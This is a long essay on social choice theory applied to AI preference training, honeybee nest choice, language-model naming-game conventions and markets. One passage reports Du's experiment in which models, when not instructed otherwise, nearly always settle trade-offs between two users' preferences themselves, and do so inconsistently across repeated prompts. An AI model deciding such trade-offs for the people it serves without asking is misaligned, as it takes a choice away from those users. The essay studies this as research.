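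Small differences in score can have large effects on behaviour. If the original model gave each of the three responses a third of the time, then after training with β = 1 it gives b 51% of the time, a 38% and c 11%. With β = 5, it gives b 82% of the time, a 18% and c almost never.

One can defend b as well as a, since two of the five raters put a last and all five rank b first or second. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring breadth of acceptability, but they also mention the classic criticism that it rewards bland options. The raters never chose between these two ways of counting, and perhaps neither did the developer, because the rule comes with the loss function, the formula that training minimises. *Differential Voting* (2026) calls the choice of loss "a normative design decision".

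### When the Borda result holds

The theorem assumes that the developer knows how all the raters would split on every pair of responses, and that each response can be given any score, regardless of the scores of the others. In real training, the developer has far fewer comparisons, and the reward model must also score responses that were not in its training data.

Missing comparisons alone can change the winner. If the developer never asks raters to compare b with c, the best fit puts a first. If the developer picks one rater at random to judge each pair, b comes first 40% of the time and a 36% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the three judgments form a cycle and all the scores are equal.

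Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter in an online textbook, also warns that the Borda interpretation fails when developers oversample some kinds of response or when different groups of raters judge different pairs. It says the Bradley-Terry model must also describe the raters correctly, but the ranking result holds even when it doesn't. For example, no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits the five raters' choices exactly, yet the fitted scores still follow the Borda order.

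Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems clean their data by reducing the ratings of each pair to the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This replaces the rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the example, the data then record only that a beats b, a beats c, and b beats c, so a comes first and b second, the reverse of their order without this step.

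### Conditions that this training violates

If the raters compare only a and b, a wins by 3 to 2. Adding c puts b ahead, although every rater ranks c below b. This reversal violates Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, as expected of the Borda count.

With language models, this weakness can appear when a model phrases the same answer in many ways. Suppose the developer adds three paraphrases of a, and the raters are evenly split between the versions. Then a wins 13.5 comparisons and b wins 13, so a now comes first, although no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone still has to define which responses count as close.

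A more surprising failure concerns unanimity (Arrow's weak Pareto condition), which Borda satisfies. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proved that reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features can violate unanimity under a wide class of loss functions, and Halpern and colleagues restate the proof.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen with a single rater. In a version with made-up numbers, the features are detail and politeness, and the rater weights politeness twice as heavily as detail. Response a is one unit more detailed than b and equally polite. Response c is 0.01 units less detailed than b and 0.01 units more polite. The rater therefore ranks them a, c, b.

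Now suppose the squares of the reward model's weights on the two features must add up to 1. Both comparisons that include a involve a large difference in detail, so the best fit puts nearly all the weight on detail. The model then scores c below b, contradicting the only rater. With several raters, no explicit limit is needed, because large weights worsen the fit wherever the raters contradict each other.

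Unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks. They also show that unanimity holds for weighted sums in an idealised case where the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space equally and all have the same length, though the model can still contradict majority preferences. The proofs establish that failures are possible but don't measure how often they occur in deployed systems. Because thousands of raters will rarely all agree, Hollender and Kraiczy apply their results mainly to training where the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and unanimity is more common.

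Like Arrow's rankings, comparisons omit how strongly people feel, so the two raters who put a last might think it dangerous or only slightly worse. One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, skips the scores and looks for the behaviour that does best in head-to-head comparison with any other. In the example it would always give a, and in Condorcet's three-voter cycle it would give each option a third of the time. According to results that Halpern and colleagues survey, when raters' choices closely track their interests, no rule based on anonymous comparisons has a smaller worst-case loss of total welfare. The worst-case loss for standard training without a drift penalty is at least about twice as large.

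### A random rater in disguise

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that a model trained on pooled ratings affects everyone's welfare exactly as if, for each query, someone picked a rater at random and followed that rater's choice. This seems to conflict with the Borda result. The proof assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features, that the queries in use resemble those in training, and that the model chooses between two responses with the fitted probabilities.

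The example of the five raters shows how both descriptions can be true. A random rater prefers a to b 60% of the time, while the fitted model chooses a over b only 42% of the time. But if each of the three pairs comes up once, both methods give the same average counts, with 1.2 for a, 1.4 for b and 0.4 for c. Anyone whose welfare depends only on how often each response appears therefore does equally well under both. This stops being true if the developer pushes the model harder towards high scores, because b then appears more often than a random rater would choose it.

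If raters always choose what they prefer, and each rater's share of the labels is the same for every query, the equivalent procedure is a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks the person who decides. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under this procedure. They also show that it is unanimous, but in a weaker sense than above. This weaker property guarantees that people get what they want if their preferences are all identical, but not that a pair is ordered correctly when people agree on that pair and differ on others.

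Under a random dictatorship, total welfare can still fall to an arbitrarily small fraction of what was possible. Suppose almost everyone slightly prefers one policy, but it would greatly harm a few people. That policy will nearly always win, because the lottery will nearly always pick someone from the majority.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from their choices between language-model responses. Pooled training and a rule that maximised total welfare each left some people worse off than a model that chose at random would have. Setting a minimum welfare level for each person prevented this but reduced average welfare, and more so as the minimum rose. These results are estimates based on 15 features of the responses, not observations of actual harm.

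Pooled training also gives people weights, even if no one states them. A person's weight is proportional to the number of comparisons they label, so people outside the pool have no weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set these weights.

### Who picks the rule

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis from the reward model to the finished system. They write an AI system as a function f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is the user's input, Pᵢ is what stakeholder i wants, and Y is the output. For any fixed X, f has the form of a social choice function. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises school students about degrees. The education authorities want it to cover both public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships, and eight institutions each want it to promote their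 own agenda.

They don't count the developer as a stakeholder, because the developer decides what f is. They acknowledge that current systems often ignore stakeholders, and suggest that this may be an even more extreme form of dictatorship. That isn't quite right in Arrow's terms, because a function that ignores everyone has no dictator among the stakeholders. Such a system can even pass the test of treating all stakeholders equally. So the form alone is a weak reason to say that a system aggregates preferences, and Bachmann and colleagues propose testing how it responds. For example, one can run the system with and without the stakeholders' input. If they all prefer the output without it, the system is using their input badly.

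There is a separate dispute about whether preferences are the right input at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the idea that serving many people means satisfying their combined preferences, but acknowledges that alignment work often combines them. The results about Borda and unanimity apply to that practice whether or not it is a good one.

Models can also combine preferences after training, when several users ask for a joint recommendation. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested who gets to pick the rule in that situation. Two users rated five options, and the model had to recommend one. In this case from the experiment, the option with the highest total is not the one with the best lower rating:

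| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Du used 1,200 conflicts of this kind, half with random ratings and half with real film ratings, and gave each model every conflict in three versions. In the first, the user asked for a recommendation. In the second, the user also told the model not to decide how to trade off the preferences, and to ask when reasonable methods gave different results. In the third, the user told the model to choose a method itself. The table shows how often the models recommended a single option, and how often they picked the option with the highest total when free to choose the method.

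| Model | No instruction | Users keep the choice | Model may choose | Highest total, random ratings | Highest total, film ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 0.08% | 100% | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9% | 0% | 100% | 52.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.1% | 0% | 100% | 81.0% | 86.0% |

The near-zero column mostly shows that the models followed an explicit instruction to ask. The first column is more informative, because it shows that without instructions the models nearly always settled the trade-off themselves. They weren't applying a stable rule, since repeating an identical prompt changed the recommendation in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. All three models applied both rules without error when Du told them which one to use, so bad arithmetic doesn't explain the variation. The experiment covers only pairs of users with numerical ratings,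 and the preferences of real groups may be harder to determine.

### One agent for each person

All four questions have answers when there is a single shared model. The model's behaviour is the shared outcome, the ratings are the inputs, training turns the ratings into behaviour, and the developer treats the result as a decision about what everyone will get. Social choice theory therefore applies even though the raters never made a decision together. Someone who thinks the theory requires a collective decision can reply that the developer made one for the raters by releasing one model.

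That reply doesn't work if each person has a separate agent. Suppose each of the five raters gets a personal assistant. Three of the assistants answer a, two answer b, and nobody has to compromise. Only the answer to the first question changes, because there are now five private outcomes instead of a shared one. The group doesn't need a ranking of a and b, so it doesn't matter whether Borda or majority rule would pick the winner.

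Personal assistants are rarely this separate. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting a full model to each user takes more data than most users supply, so developers adapt a shared model using a few of each user's choices. The shared model is still trained on pooled data, so the results about pooled training apply to it.

People may also care about the answers that others get. Stanford's textbook chapter calls such preferences "nosy", for example not wanting anyone else to see instructions for building a bomb. If enough people have such preferences, the whole set of private answers becomes an outcome they disagree about. A society can also decide collectively which matters to leave to individuals. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) suggests that people who disagree about the best choice may still agree that AI systems and their operators should be free to choose for themselves, for instance when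 designing a new product. Social choice theory could then help decide which matters to leave to individual choice, even if it were little help in making those choices.

The agents' actions may also affect each other. If five assistants try to book the last table at a restaurant, their actions produce one result for all five people. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) warns that handling disagreement badly could create conflict between AI systems that represent different groups. Such cases again have a shared outcome, but the third question becomes hard to answer: whether a rule links that outcome to people's preferences. No training step combines the five people's preferences about the table. The result depends on what each assistant does, how the booking system handles competing requests, and perhaps which request arrives first.

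The Borda theorem and the results about paraphrases and unanimity in reward models don't apply to this case, because they describe what happens when a developer fits scores to pooled comparisons, and nobody does that here. Arrow's theorem applies to a social ranking however it is produced, but the booking yields only a single outcome. If the same preferences can lead to different bookings depending on timing, the preferences don't determine even that outcome.

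## Honeybee swarms and language-model populations that agree without a ballot

A group can settle on one option without anyone collecting votes or training a shared model. Honeybees do this when they look for a new home, and populations of language models do it in experiments where pairs of agents try to use the same word. Each member responds only to the few others it meets, yet the group usually agrees in the end.

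### How a swarm finds a home

In late spring or early summer, a large honeybee colony divides. The queen leaves with about two-thirds of the workers, and several hundred of these bees, the scouts, search for a nest site. A scout that finds a good site returns to the swarm and shows other bees where it is with a waggle dance. The better she judges the site, the longer she dances. Other scouts are more likely to inspect a site that many bees are dancing for, and they may then dance for it too. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* describes how a scout can also give a stop-signal to a bee dancing for a rival site, and how a bee that receives several of these becomes uncommitted again.

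The swarm moves once support for one site reaches a quorum, which is enough scouts to decide but not all of them. House-hunting ants also move by quorum, according to *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds* (Masuda, O'shea-Wheller and colleagues, 2015).

Swarms usually choose the best available site. To find out why, List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2008), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, simulated 200 scouts and five sites with qualities of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. (List also wrote the encyclopedia entry on social choice theory.) In each period, a scout that isn't dancing starts to dance for site j with probability

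pⱼ = (1 − λ)πⱼ + λfⱼ

Here πⱼ is her chance of finding the site unaided (5% for each site), fⱼ is the share of scouts already dancing for it, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the dances influence her. With λ = 0.8, she has a 1% chance of starting to dance for a site that no scout is dancing for, and 9% if a tenth of the scouts are.

How long a scout dances depends on her own inspection of the site. The duration is the site's quality multiplied by a random error, whose spread σ measures how unreliable the scouts are. A scout at the best site dances longer than a scout at the second-best about 65% of the time when σ = 0.2, but only 53% of the time when σ = 1.

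List and colleagues ran each setting 250 times and applied two tests for a winner. Under the weak test, a site wins if more scouts are dancing for it than for any other. Under the strong test, a site needs more than twice as many dancers as the runner-up, and over a fifth of all scouts must be dancing. The table shows how often the best site won.

| Influence of the dances | Reliable scouts, strong test | Reliable scouts, weak test | Unreliable scouts, strong test | Unreliable scouts, weak test |
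|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (λ = 0.8) | 98.4% | 100% | 79.6% | 94.8% |
| Medium (λ = 0.5) | 41.6% | 90.4% | 37.6% | 88.0% |
| Low (λ = 0.2) | 4.4% | 70.4% | 2.8% | 76.0% |

When scouts strongly influence each other, even poor judges usually find the best site, because small differences compound. A dance of ten periods gives other scouts about 11% more chances to follow it than a dance of nine. The recruits then recruit others, and an advantage of 11% per round grows to a factor of about two after seven rounds.

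When influence is low, the swarm more often fails to agree than agrees on a bad site. With reliable scouts and λ = 0.2, the best site passed the strong test 11 times, the second-best passed once, and no site passed in the other 238 runs. (The comparison between reliable and unreliable scouts isn't quite clean. Because the error multiplies the quality, a larger σ also makes the average dance about 1.6 times as long, which helps support build up. List and colleagues report similar results when the error is added instead.)

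In all these runs, every scout inspects a site before dancing for it. List and colleagues also tried scouts that mimic, joining a dance for a length of time unrelated to the site's quality. When all scouts mimic, they still converge, but on whichever site gains early support by chance. In the run they show, this was the second-worst site. When scouts ignore the dances completely, no clear winner emerges. The swarm does best when dances strongly influence which site a scout inspects but not how good she thinks it is. Independent first drafts helped panels of language models for a similar reason.

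### Why the swarm's move counts as a decision

Seeley and Buhrman (2001), who tested how well real swarms choose, define decision making as the process of choosing a course of action from several alternatives. This definition doesn't require anyone to deliberate or to know what the group is doing. A swarm fits it well because it can live in only one place, so the outcome is clearly shared.

*How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* notes that most bees never visit any site, and that most of those that do visit only one. A typical scout therefore has an opinion about one site but no ranking of all five. Arrow's theorem takes full rankings as its inputs, so it doesn't apply here. The jury theorem fits better, because List and colleagues assume that the bees all want the best site and differ only in what they have learned about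 it.

A rule links these inputs to the outcome in two senses. In the first, List and colleagues describe a consensus criterion, such as a quorum, as a "mapping" from the pattern of dances to a chosen site, which is close to the definition of an aggregation rule. But those dances result from earlier dances. In the second sense, the rule is the whole process, which turns the scouts' assessments into a chosen site partly by chance. With unreliable scouts and high influence, the best of the same five sites won 199 runs under the strong test, the second-best won 5, and 46 runs had no winner.

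The swarm's choice depends partly on chance, but that alone doesn't stop it from being a rule. A random dictatorship also uses a lottery, and social choice theorists study it as a rule that assigns probabilities to outcomes. The swarm's lottery favours better sites. *Independence and interdependence in the nest-site choice by honeybee swarms* (Galla, 2010) simplifies the model so that it can be analysed with the tools of statistical physics.

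The swarm also uses the result. After the quorum, bees that danced for other sites fly to the chosen one, as do all the bees that inspected none. In *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making*, Reina, Valentini and colleagues (2015) turned the bees' method into guidelines for engineers who want many separate machines to choose together. This is a procedural use of the theory without ballots.

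### Language models that agree on a name

The naming game is a standard experiment on how conventions arise. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups that usually had 24 agents, all copies of one language model. The software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list that usually contains ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees the results of its last five interactions. Its instructions describe a game between two players and never mention a population.

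All four models tested, from 2023 and 2024, formed group-wide conventions. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, and so did groups choosing from all 26 letters. To see which names won, the researchers then offered only two, Q and M. The table shows how often a single agent with no history chose M, how many groups settled on M, and what share of a group had to insist on the other letter to overturn an established convention.

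| Model | First choice is M | Groups settling on M | Share needed to overturn M | Share needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 12.5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |

None of the models has a statistically significant preference for either letter at first, but three of them nearly always end up with M. (The result for Claude could be luck, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.) The bias appears once agents have a history. A Llama 3.1 agent that has failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chooses M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it chooses Q only 45% of the time. M therefore gains a small lead by the third interaction, more agents encounter it,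 and their successes with it reinforce the lead.

The last two columns come from groups in which every agent remembered only one letter. The researchers added committed agents that always played the other letter, and found the smallest number that could convert everyone else. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q switched to M without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, conversion took committed members making up about 25% of the group.

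### Doubts and later tests

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question whether the agents create a convention. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game in which they should repeat a successful choice. The agents may simply be reproducing social science from their training data.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models they questioned all responded as if they faced a single partner. If each pair stuck to the first name it matched on, different pairs would stick to different names and the group would never agree. I find this argument persuasive, but limited. Knowing the game may explain why the agents try to match, but it doesn't explain why agents with no initial preference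 choose M in all 40 groups.

An independent test supports the basic result but suggests it is more fragile. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with twelve open-weight models, and ten formed conventions. Seven of these switched when between 20% and 40% of the group was committed to another name, and two resisted even 40%. At first, every agent saw the names in the same order, whereas Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the lists from the start. When each agent got its own shuffled list, seven of the eight models tested still agreed every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The format of the prompt could also affect agreement. Phi-3 agreed in 90% of runs when a sentence described the agent's persona, but in none when a table gave the same information.

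Agreement isn't guaranteed in larger groups either. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models could agree on an arbitrary choice only in groups below a certain size, which varied by model.

### Whether preferences select the winning word

Chance has less effect on which word wins as groups grow, which makes it easier to see a rule from preferences to outcomes. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate much larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs won by "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the groups grew. Above a certain size, every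 group that agrees settles on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

This looks like a stable rule, but it isn't clear that its inputs are preferences. The instructions tell agents to maximise their points, and a match earns 100 points whichever word they match on. If we take this goal as their preference, every agent is indifferent between the words. The preference profile is then the same in every experiment, so it can't explain why different words win.

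We could instead treat an agent's first choice as its preference, but first choices don't reliably predict what the group settles on. "Her" and "his" start out almost equally popular with all four models, yet two of the models settle on "her" and two on "his". For Llama 3.1, single agents lean towards "straight" over "gay", while groups of six or more lean towards "gay". If the initial leaning is a preference, every agent prefers "straight" and these groups tend to adopt "gay", which violates weak Pareto. That would be a serious failure for a voting rule, but here it may only show that a first guess is a poor measure of what an agent wants.

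The full set of probabilities predicts the winner in large, well-mixed groups, but it describes how an agent reacts, not what it wants. Reactions alone don't make an outcome a social choice, because falling dominoes also react to one another and have no preferences.

The agents' reactions alone don't always determine which word wins, because the winner can also depend on which agents can meet. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) put the same simulated agents on networks where each could meet only certain others. The same word usually won on every network, in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. But among 100,000 GPT-4o agents, "she" always beat "he" when all of them could meet each other, and "he" always won when each had only four neighbours.

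An agent's influence also depends on its position in the network. On the most uneven network, the typical share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% if they held the best-connected positions, 16% if they held random ones, and 35% if they held the least-connected. One could count the network as part of the rule, much as an agenda is part of a committee's procedure, but the rule would then treat identical agents very unequally.

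### Converging and deciding

*Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* distinguishes consensus decisions, where a group chooses between exclusive options and stays together, from combined decisions, where individuals influence each other without aiming at a single result. The naming population seems to make combined decisions, since each agent is only trying to match one partner.

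This can't be the whole difference, because a single bee probably isn't aiming at a group decision either. The clearer difference is that the swarm decides on a site, with a quorum ending the search and the bees flying, whereas the population in the naming game only converges on a word. The researchers declare a consensus when, for example, 98% of recent interactions succeed, but the agents go on choosing words as before, and the convention lasts only as long as they keep reproducing it.

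Even if an aggregation rule doesn't need a final step, or anyone who knows about it, the outcome of a social choice has to depend on the members' preferences. The agents in the second case do reach a shared outcome with consequences for every member: one word prevails, and an agent that departs from it loses 50 points instead of gaining 100. But these experiments give the agents no differing preferences about the words, and, as with the two firms that both needed both files, the preferences leave more than one equilibrium open.

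Social choice theory applies more clearly when it is used to evaluate outcomes. Suppose 4 of 24 Claude agents insist on Q and the other 20 stay with M, since it takes five committed agents to overturn the convention. If partners are picked at random, each of the 20 earns about 74 points per interaction, and each of the four loses about 30. If everyone used Q, each would earn 100. With points as the measure of welfare, weak Pareto therefore ranks agreement on Q above the existing situation, even though no agent can see this or bring it about alone.

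An experiment could also address the procedural question by giving some agents extra points for matching on Q and others extra points for matching on M. Researchers could then compare different preference profiles and test whether the winning word follows the majority preference, or at least a unanimous one. Flint Ashery and colleagues suggest studying unequal payoffs in future work.

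## Markets, where everyone chooses separately

Traders in a market want different things, unlike the agents in the naming game, who had no differing preferences about which word won. The traders' separate purchases and sales together determine who gets what. The oldest form of the dispute over separately acting agents is about whether this makes the market a method of social choice, and it goes back to the article in which Arrow first published his theorem.

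### Why Arrow included the market

*A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (Arrow, 1950) says that a capitalist democracy makes social choices in essentially two ways, by voting and through the market. Both combine many people's tastes, whereas under a dictatorship or a strict religious code a single will makes the choices. Arrow asked whether the results of voting and markets could be as consistent as one person's choices.

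Arrow's alternatives are social states, complete descriptions of how much of each good each person has, how much each person works, how producers use the available resources, and what the community provides collectively. Trading leads to one of these states. Arrow writes that if people start with a given distribution of purchasing power and trade under perfect competition, their tastes uniquely determine which state they reach.

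Arrow also saw that markets respond to fewer preferences than a vote could. Someone may enjoy a neighbour's well-tended lawn, but in a free market that feeling has no direct influence on the result. Only people's tastes for their own consumption count. This might seem to offer a way out of the theorem, since the rule no longer has to handle every possible ranking of social states. Arrow closed it with an example in which two people divide ten units each of two goods. He doesn't name the goods, but they could be loaves and bottles:

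| Distribution | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 loaves, 1 bottle | 5 loaves, 9 bottles |
| 2 | 4 loaves, 2 bottles | 6 loaves, 8 bottles |
| 3 | 3 loaves, 3 bottles | 7 loaves, 7 bottles |

From each row of the table to the next, each person gets more of one good and less of the other. Even people who care only about their own share could therefore rank the three distributions in any order, and three freely ranked alternatives are enough for the proof. The way out does work if there is only one good. Everyone then ranks states by how much of it they get, so no one's ranking changes. A group could rank states by total output and put those with equal output in any order.

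Arrow concluded that "the market mechanism does not create a rational social choice". In the 1963 edition of his book, he added that the market satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it must violate some other condition. He thought this was clearly collective rationality, his name for the social ordering condition (quoted in Denis, *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, 2017).

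The inference holds only if a market is a social welfare function, and it isn't obvious that trading produces a ranking of anything.

### Buchanan's reply

In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), Buchanan argued that the market "does not belong in the category of collective choice at all" (quoted in Denis). People who buy bread aren't deciding how much bread society should have or who should get it. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock wrote that collective choice requires two or more decision-makers to agree on a single alternative. A buyer and a seller agree on the terms of their sale, but nobody agrees to the overall allocation that results from all the sales.

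Buchanan also objected to calling a group's choices rational or irrational, because this treats the group as a being with an existence of its own. Arrow answered in 1963 that he meant only that the social choices for a given set of individual rankings are consistent with an ordering. His 1950 article does define rationality this way, but it also justifies the requirement by analogy with a consumer who ranks all the options once and then takes the best one available. Buchanan could fairly ask why a society should resemble that consumer, so Denis goes too far in calling the objection "wholly untrue".

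Buchanan's most important point is that a process for making decisions differs from a rule for ranking social states, so the process may work well even if no such rule exists. Denis replies that any regular process implements a rule, whether or not anyone knows the rule. He is right about aggregation rules in general, but a social welfare function has to produce an *ordering* of social states, and trading produces only an allocation.

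Denis makes a stronger case that Buchanan misread a passage in Arrow. Arrow had asked what an observer could infer about people's rankings just from knowing that they prefer more goods to fewer. The observer can't tell whether someone prefers two loaves and one bottle to one loaf and two bottles, so this "known preference" is incomplete. Buchanan thought that people's own rankings were incomplete, and concluded that no one could build a social ranking from them. But Arrow assumes throughout that people's own rankings are complete.

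Denis also claims that the allocation resulting from trade is a collective decision that traders make "without knowing or willing it". The allocation is a shared outcome, because one person can have the last loaf only if nobody else does. But nobody treats it as the group's own choice, so calling it a decision contradicts Buchanan without answering his argument.

### Selecting an allocation and ranking all of them

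Arrow and Buchanan disagree partly because they address different questions: whether a market selects an allocation, and whether it ranks all possible allocations.

A market usually does select one, although preferences alone don't determine which. Suppose a seller would accept any price above £10 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to £20. Any price in between leaves both better off, so the same preferences are compatible with many outcomes. A second seller who would accept £12 for an identical lamp keeps the price at or below £12, but a range remains. Arrow's claim that tastes and purchasing power uniquely determine the result is an idealisation. (Even under perfect competition, some economies have several sets of prices at which supply equals demand.)

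The outcome also depends on who owns what at the start. If two traders swapped all their possessions before the market opened, the same preferences would usually lead to a different allocation. If initial ownership is fixed and each preference profile leads to only one allocation, the market contains an aggregation rule, namely a social choice function from preferences to allocations.

Traders reach one allocation, but their trades don't show how society should rank two others that they never reached. One could try to derive a ranking from consent, putting x above y if moving from y to x would benefit someone and harm nobody. This ranking has no cycles and meets all of Arrow's conditions except social ordering, which it fails because it leaves x and y unranked whenever one person prefers x and another prefers y. On this reading, Arrow's diagnosis is correct, but the ranking is incomplete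 rather than inconsistent, and Buchanan could reply that traders never need the missing comparisons.

### A comparison that reverses

Governments often need those comparisons. If abolishing a tax helps some people and hurts others, unanimous consent gives no answer. Arrow discusses a test that the economist Nicholas Kaldor had proposed for such cases. Under this test, state x is better than state y if someone could redistribute the goods in x so that everybody would be better off than in y, even if nobody does. Another economist, Tibor Scitovsky, soon pointed out that the test can favour x over y and y over x at the same time.

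Suppose Ann has bread and Bob has wine, and each would rather have one unit of each good than two units of their own good. The table shows the two possible states and one way to redistribute the goods in each.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| State x | 2 bread | 1 wine |
| State y | 1 bread | 2 wine |
| Goods of y, redistributed | 1 bread, 1 wine | 1 wine |
| Goods of x, redistributed | 1 bread | 1 bread, 1 wine |

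If Bob gives Ann one wine in y, she has one of each good, which she prefers to her two bread in x, and Bob has one wine, as he does in x. So y passes the test against x. If Ann gives Bob one bread in x, he has one of each good, which he prefers to his two wine in y, and Ann has one bread, as she does in y. So x also passes the test against y. The test therefore ranks each state above the other, which is impossible in an ordering.

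In these redistributions one person gains and the other breaks even, but Kaldor's test requires everybody to gain. Dividing the goods makes this possible. If Ann would still prefer one bread and nine-tenths of a wine to two bread, she can leave Bob the other tenth, and both are better off than in x. Bob can do the same for Ann in the other direction.

Trading produces no such contradiction. Suppose the goods come in whole units, and each person would rather have one unit of their own good than one unit of the other's. In x, Ann would swap a bread for Bob's only wine, but Bob would refuse. In y, Bob would swap a wine for Ann's only bread, but Ann would refuse. They therefore stay at whichever of the two allocations they start from, and nobody has to say which is better.

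In a 1963 footnote quoted by Denis, Arrow equates the market's violation of collective rationality with the intersection of community indifference curves. Such a curve contains all the totals of bread and wine that are just enough to keep everyone as well off as in a particular state. The total in y is more than enough to keep Ann and Bob as well off as in x, and the total in x is more than enough to keep them as well off as in y, so the two curves cross. Using such curves means treating a whole population as one consumer with one ranking, and the crossing shows that this can fail even when every trade is voluntary and every trader is consistent. This limits what economists can conclude about social welfare from market outcomes, but it doesn't show that the trading went wrong.

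### Planners and traders

Boettke and Leeson belong to the Austrian school of economics, which is sceptical of planning. In *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making* (2002), they used Buchanan's distinction to argue against market socialism, in which the public owns the means of production and planners try to match the results of a competitive market. In their view, planners need a social ranking to know which efficient allocation to aim for, and Arrow proved that no democratic method can supply one. A market does not need the ranking, which is at best an economist's description of a result traders have already reached. They quote a 1997 letter in which Buchanan wrote that if we cannot aggregate individual preferences, "socialism is impossible".

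Denis answers that neither markets nor plans appear in the proof of Arrow's theorem, so by default it applies equally to both. He also complains that Boettke and Leeson use "social welfare function" for the ranking, when Arrow means the process that produces it. He is right about the term, but their argument doesn't depend on it. Unlike someone buying a loaf of bread, a planner has to deliberately choose one allocation over others.

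Their conclusion is still too strong. A planner needs to select one plan, not rank every possible allocation. A planner willing to compare people's welfare can also produce the full ranking, because Arrow's theorem applies only where such comparisons are excluded. Boettke and Leeson also accept part of what Buchanan denied, because they write that markets "amalgamate the tastes of many", though not by majority.

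In a 2023 article for Econlib, the economist Adam Martin defended Buchanan against James Broughel, who had written that a social welfare function of sorts guides the market. Martin compared this to saying that supply and demand diagrams guide markets. He argued that a social welfare function is a tool for evaluating outcomes, and that people can judge markets by many other standards, including efficiency, economic growth, natural rights and mere agreement. Broughel replied on Econlib that economists still use social welfare functions to study climate change, taxation and growth.

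Martin is right that markets run without a social welfare function, but economists do use such functions to evaluate outcomes, as Broughel points out. Some of Martin's alternatives are closer to social choice theory than he suggests. Calling one allocation more efficient than another because somebody gains and nobody loses means ranking the two by individual preferences, as an aggregation rule does. Natural rights are a better example of a different standard, because they can concern how people acquired what they have.

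### Whether prices supply what rankings lack

Denis rejects the Austrian argument but suggests a better one that its supporters could try. Arrow's theorem takes rankings as inputs, but markets take bids. A bid of £10.51 is exactly £3.19 higher than a bid of £7.32, and if one person offers £5 for an item and another offers £6, the item goes to the higher bidder. Bids are therefore numbers that can be compared between people, so Arrow's proof does not apply.

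Denis presents this as speculation and lists several obstacles. Its supporters would have to explain what was wrong with Arrow's footnote about crossing curves. Escaping the proof also wouldn't guarantee that markets meet all the conditions. The Borda count, for example, uses more than pairwise preferences and still violates independence. Nor would markets be specially exempt, because any voting method that used similar numbers would escape too, such as one that gave each voter a budget of votes to spread over several issues. He also cites Sen's result that measuring how strongly each person prefers the options doesn't help unless the measurements are comparable between people.

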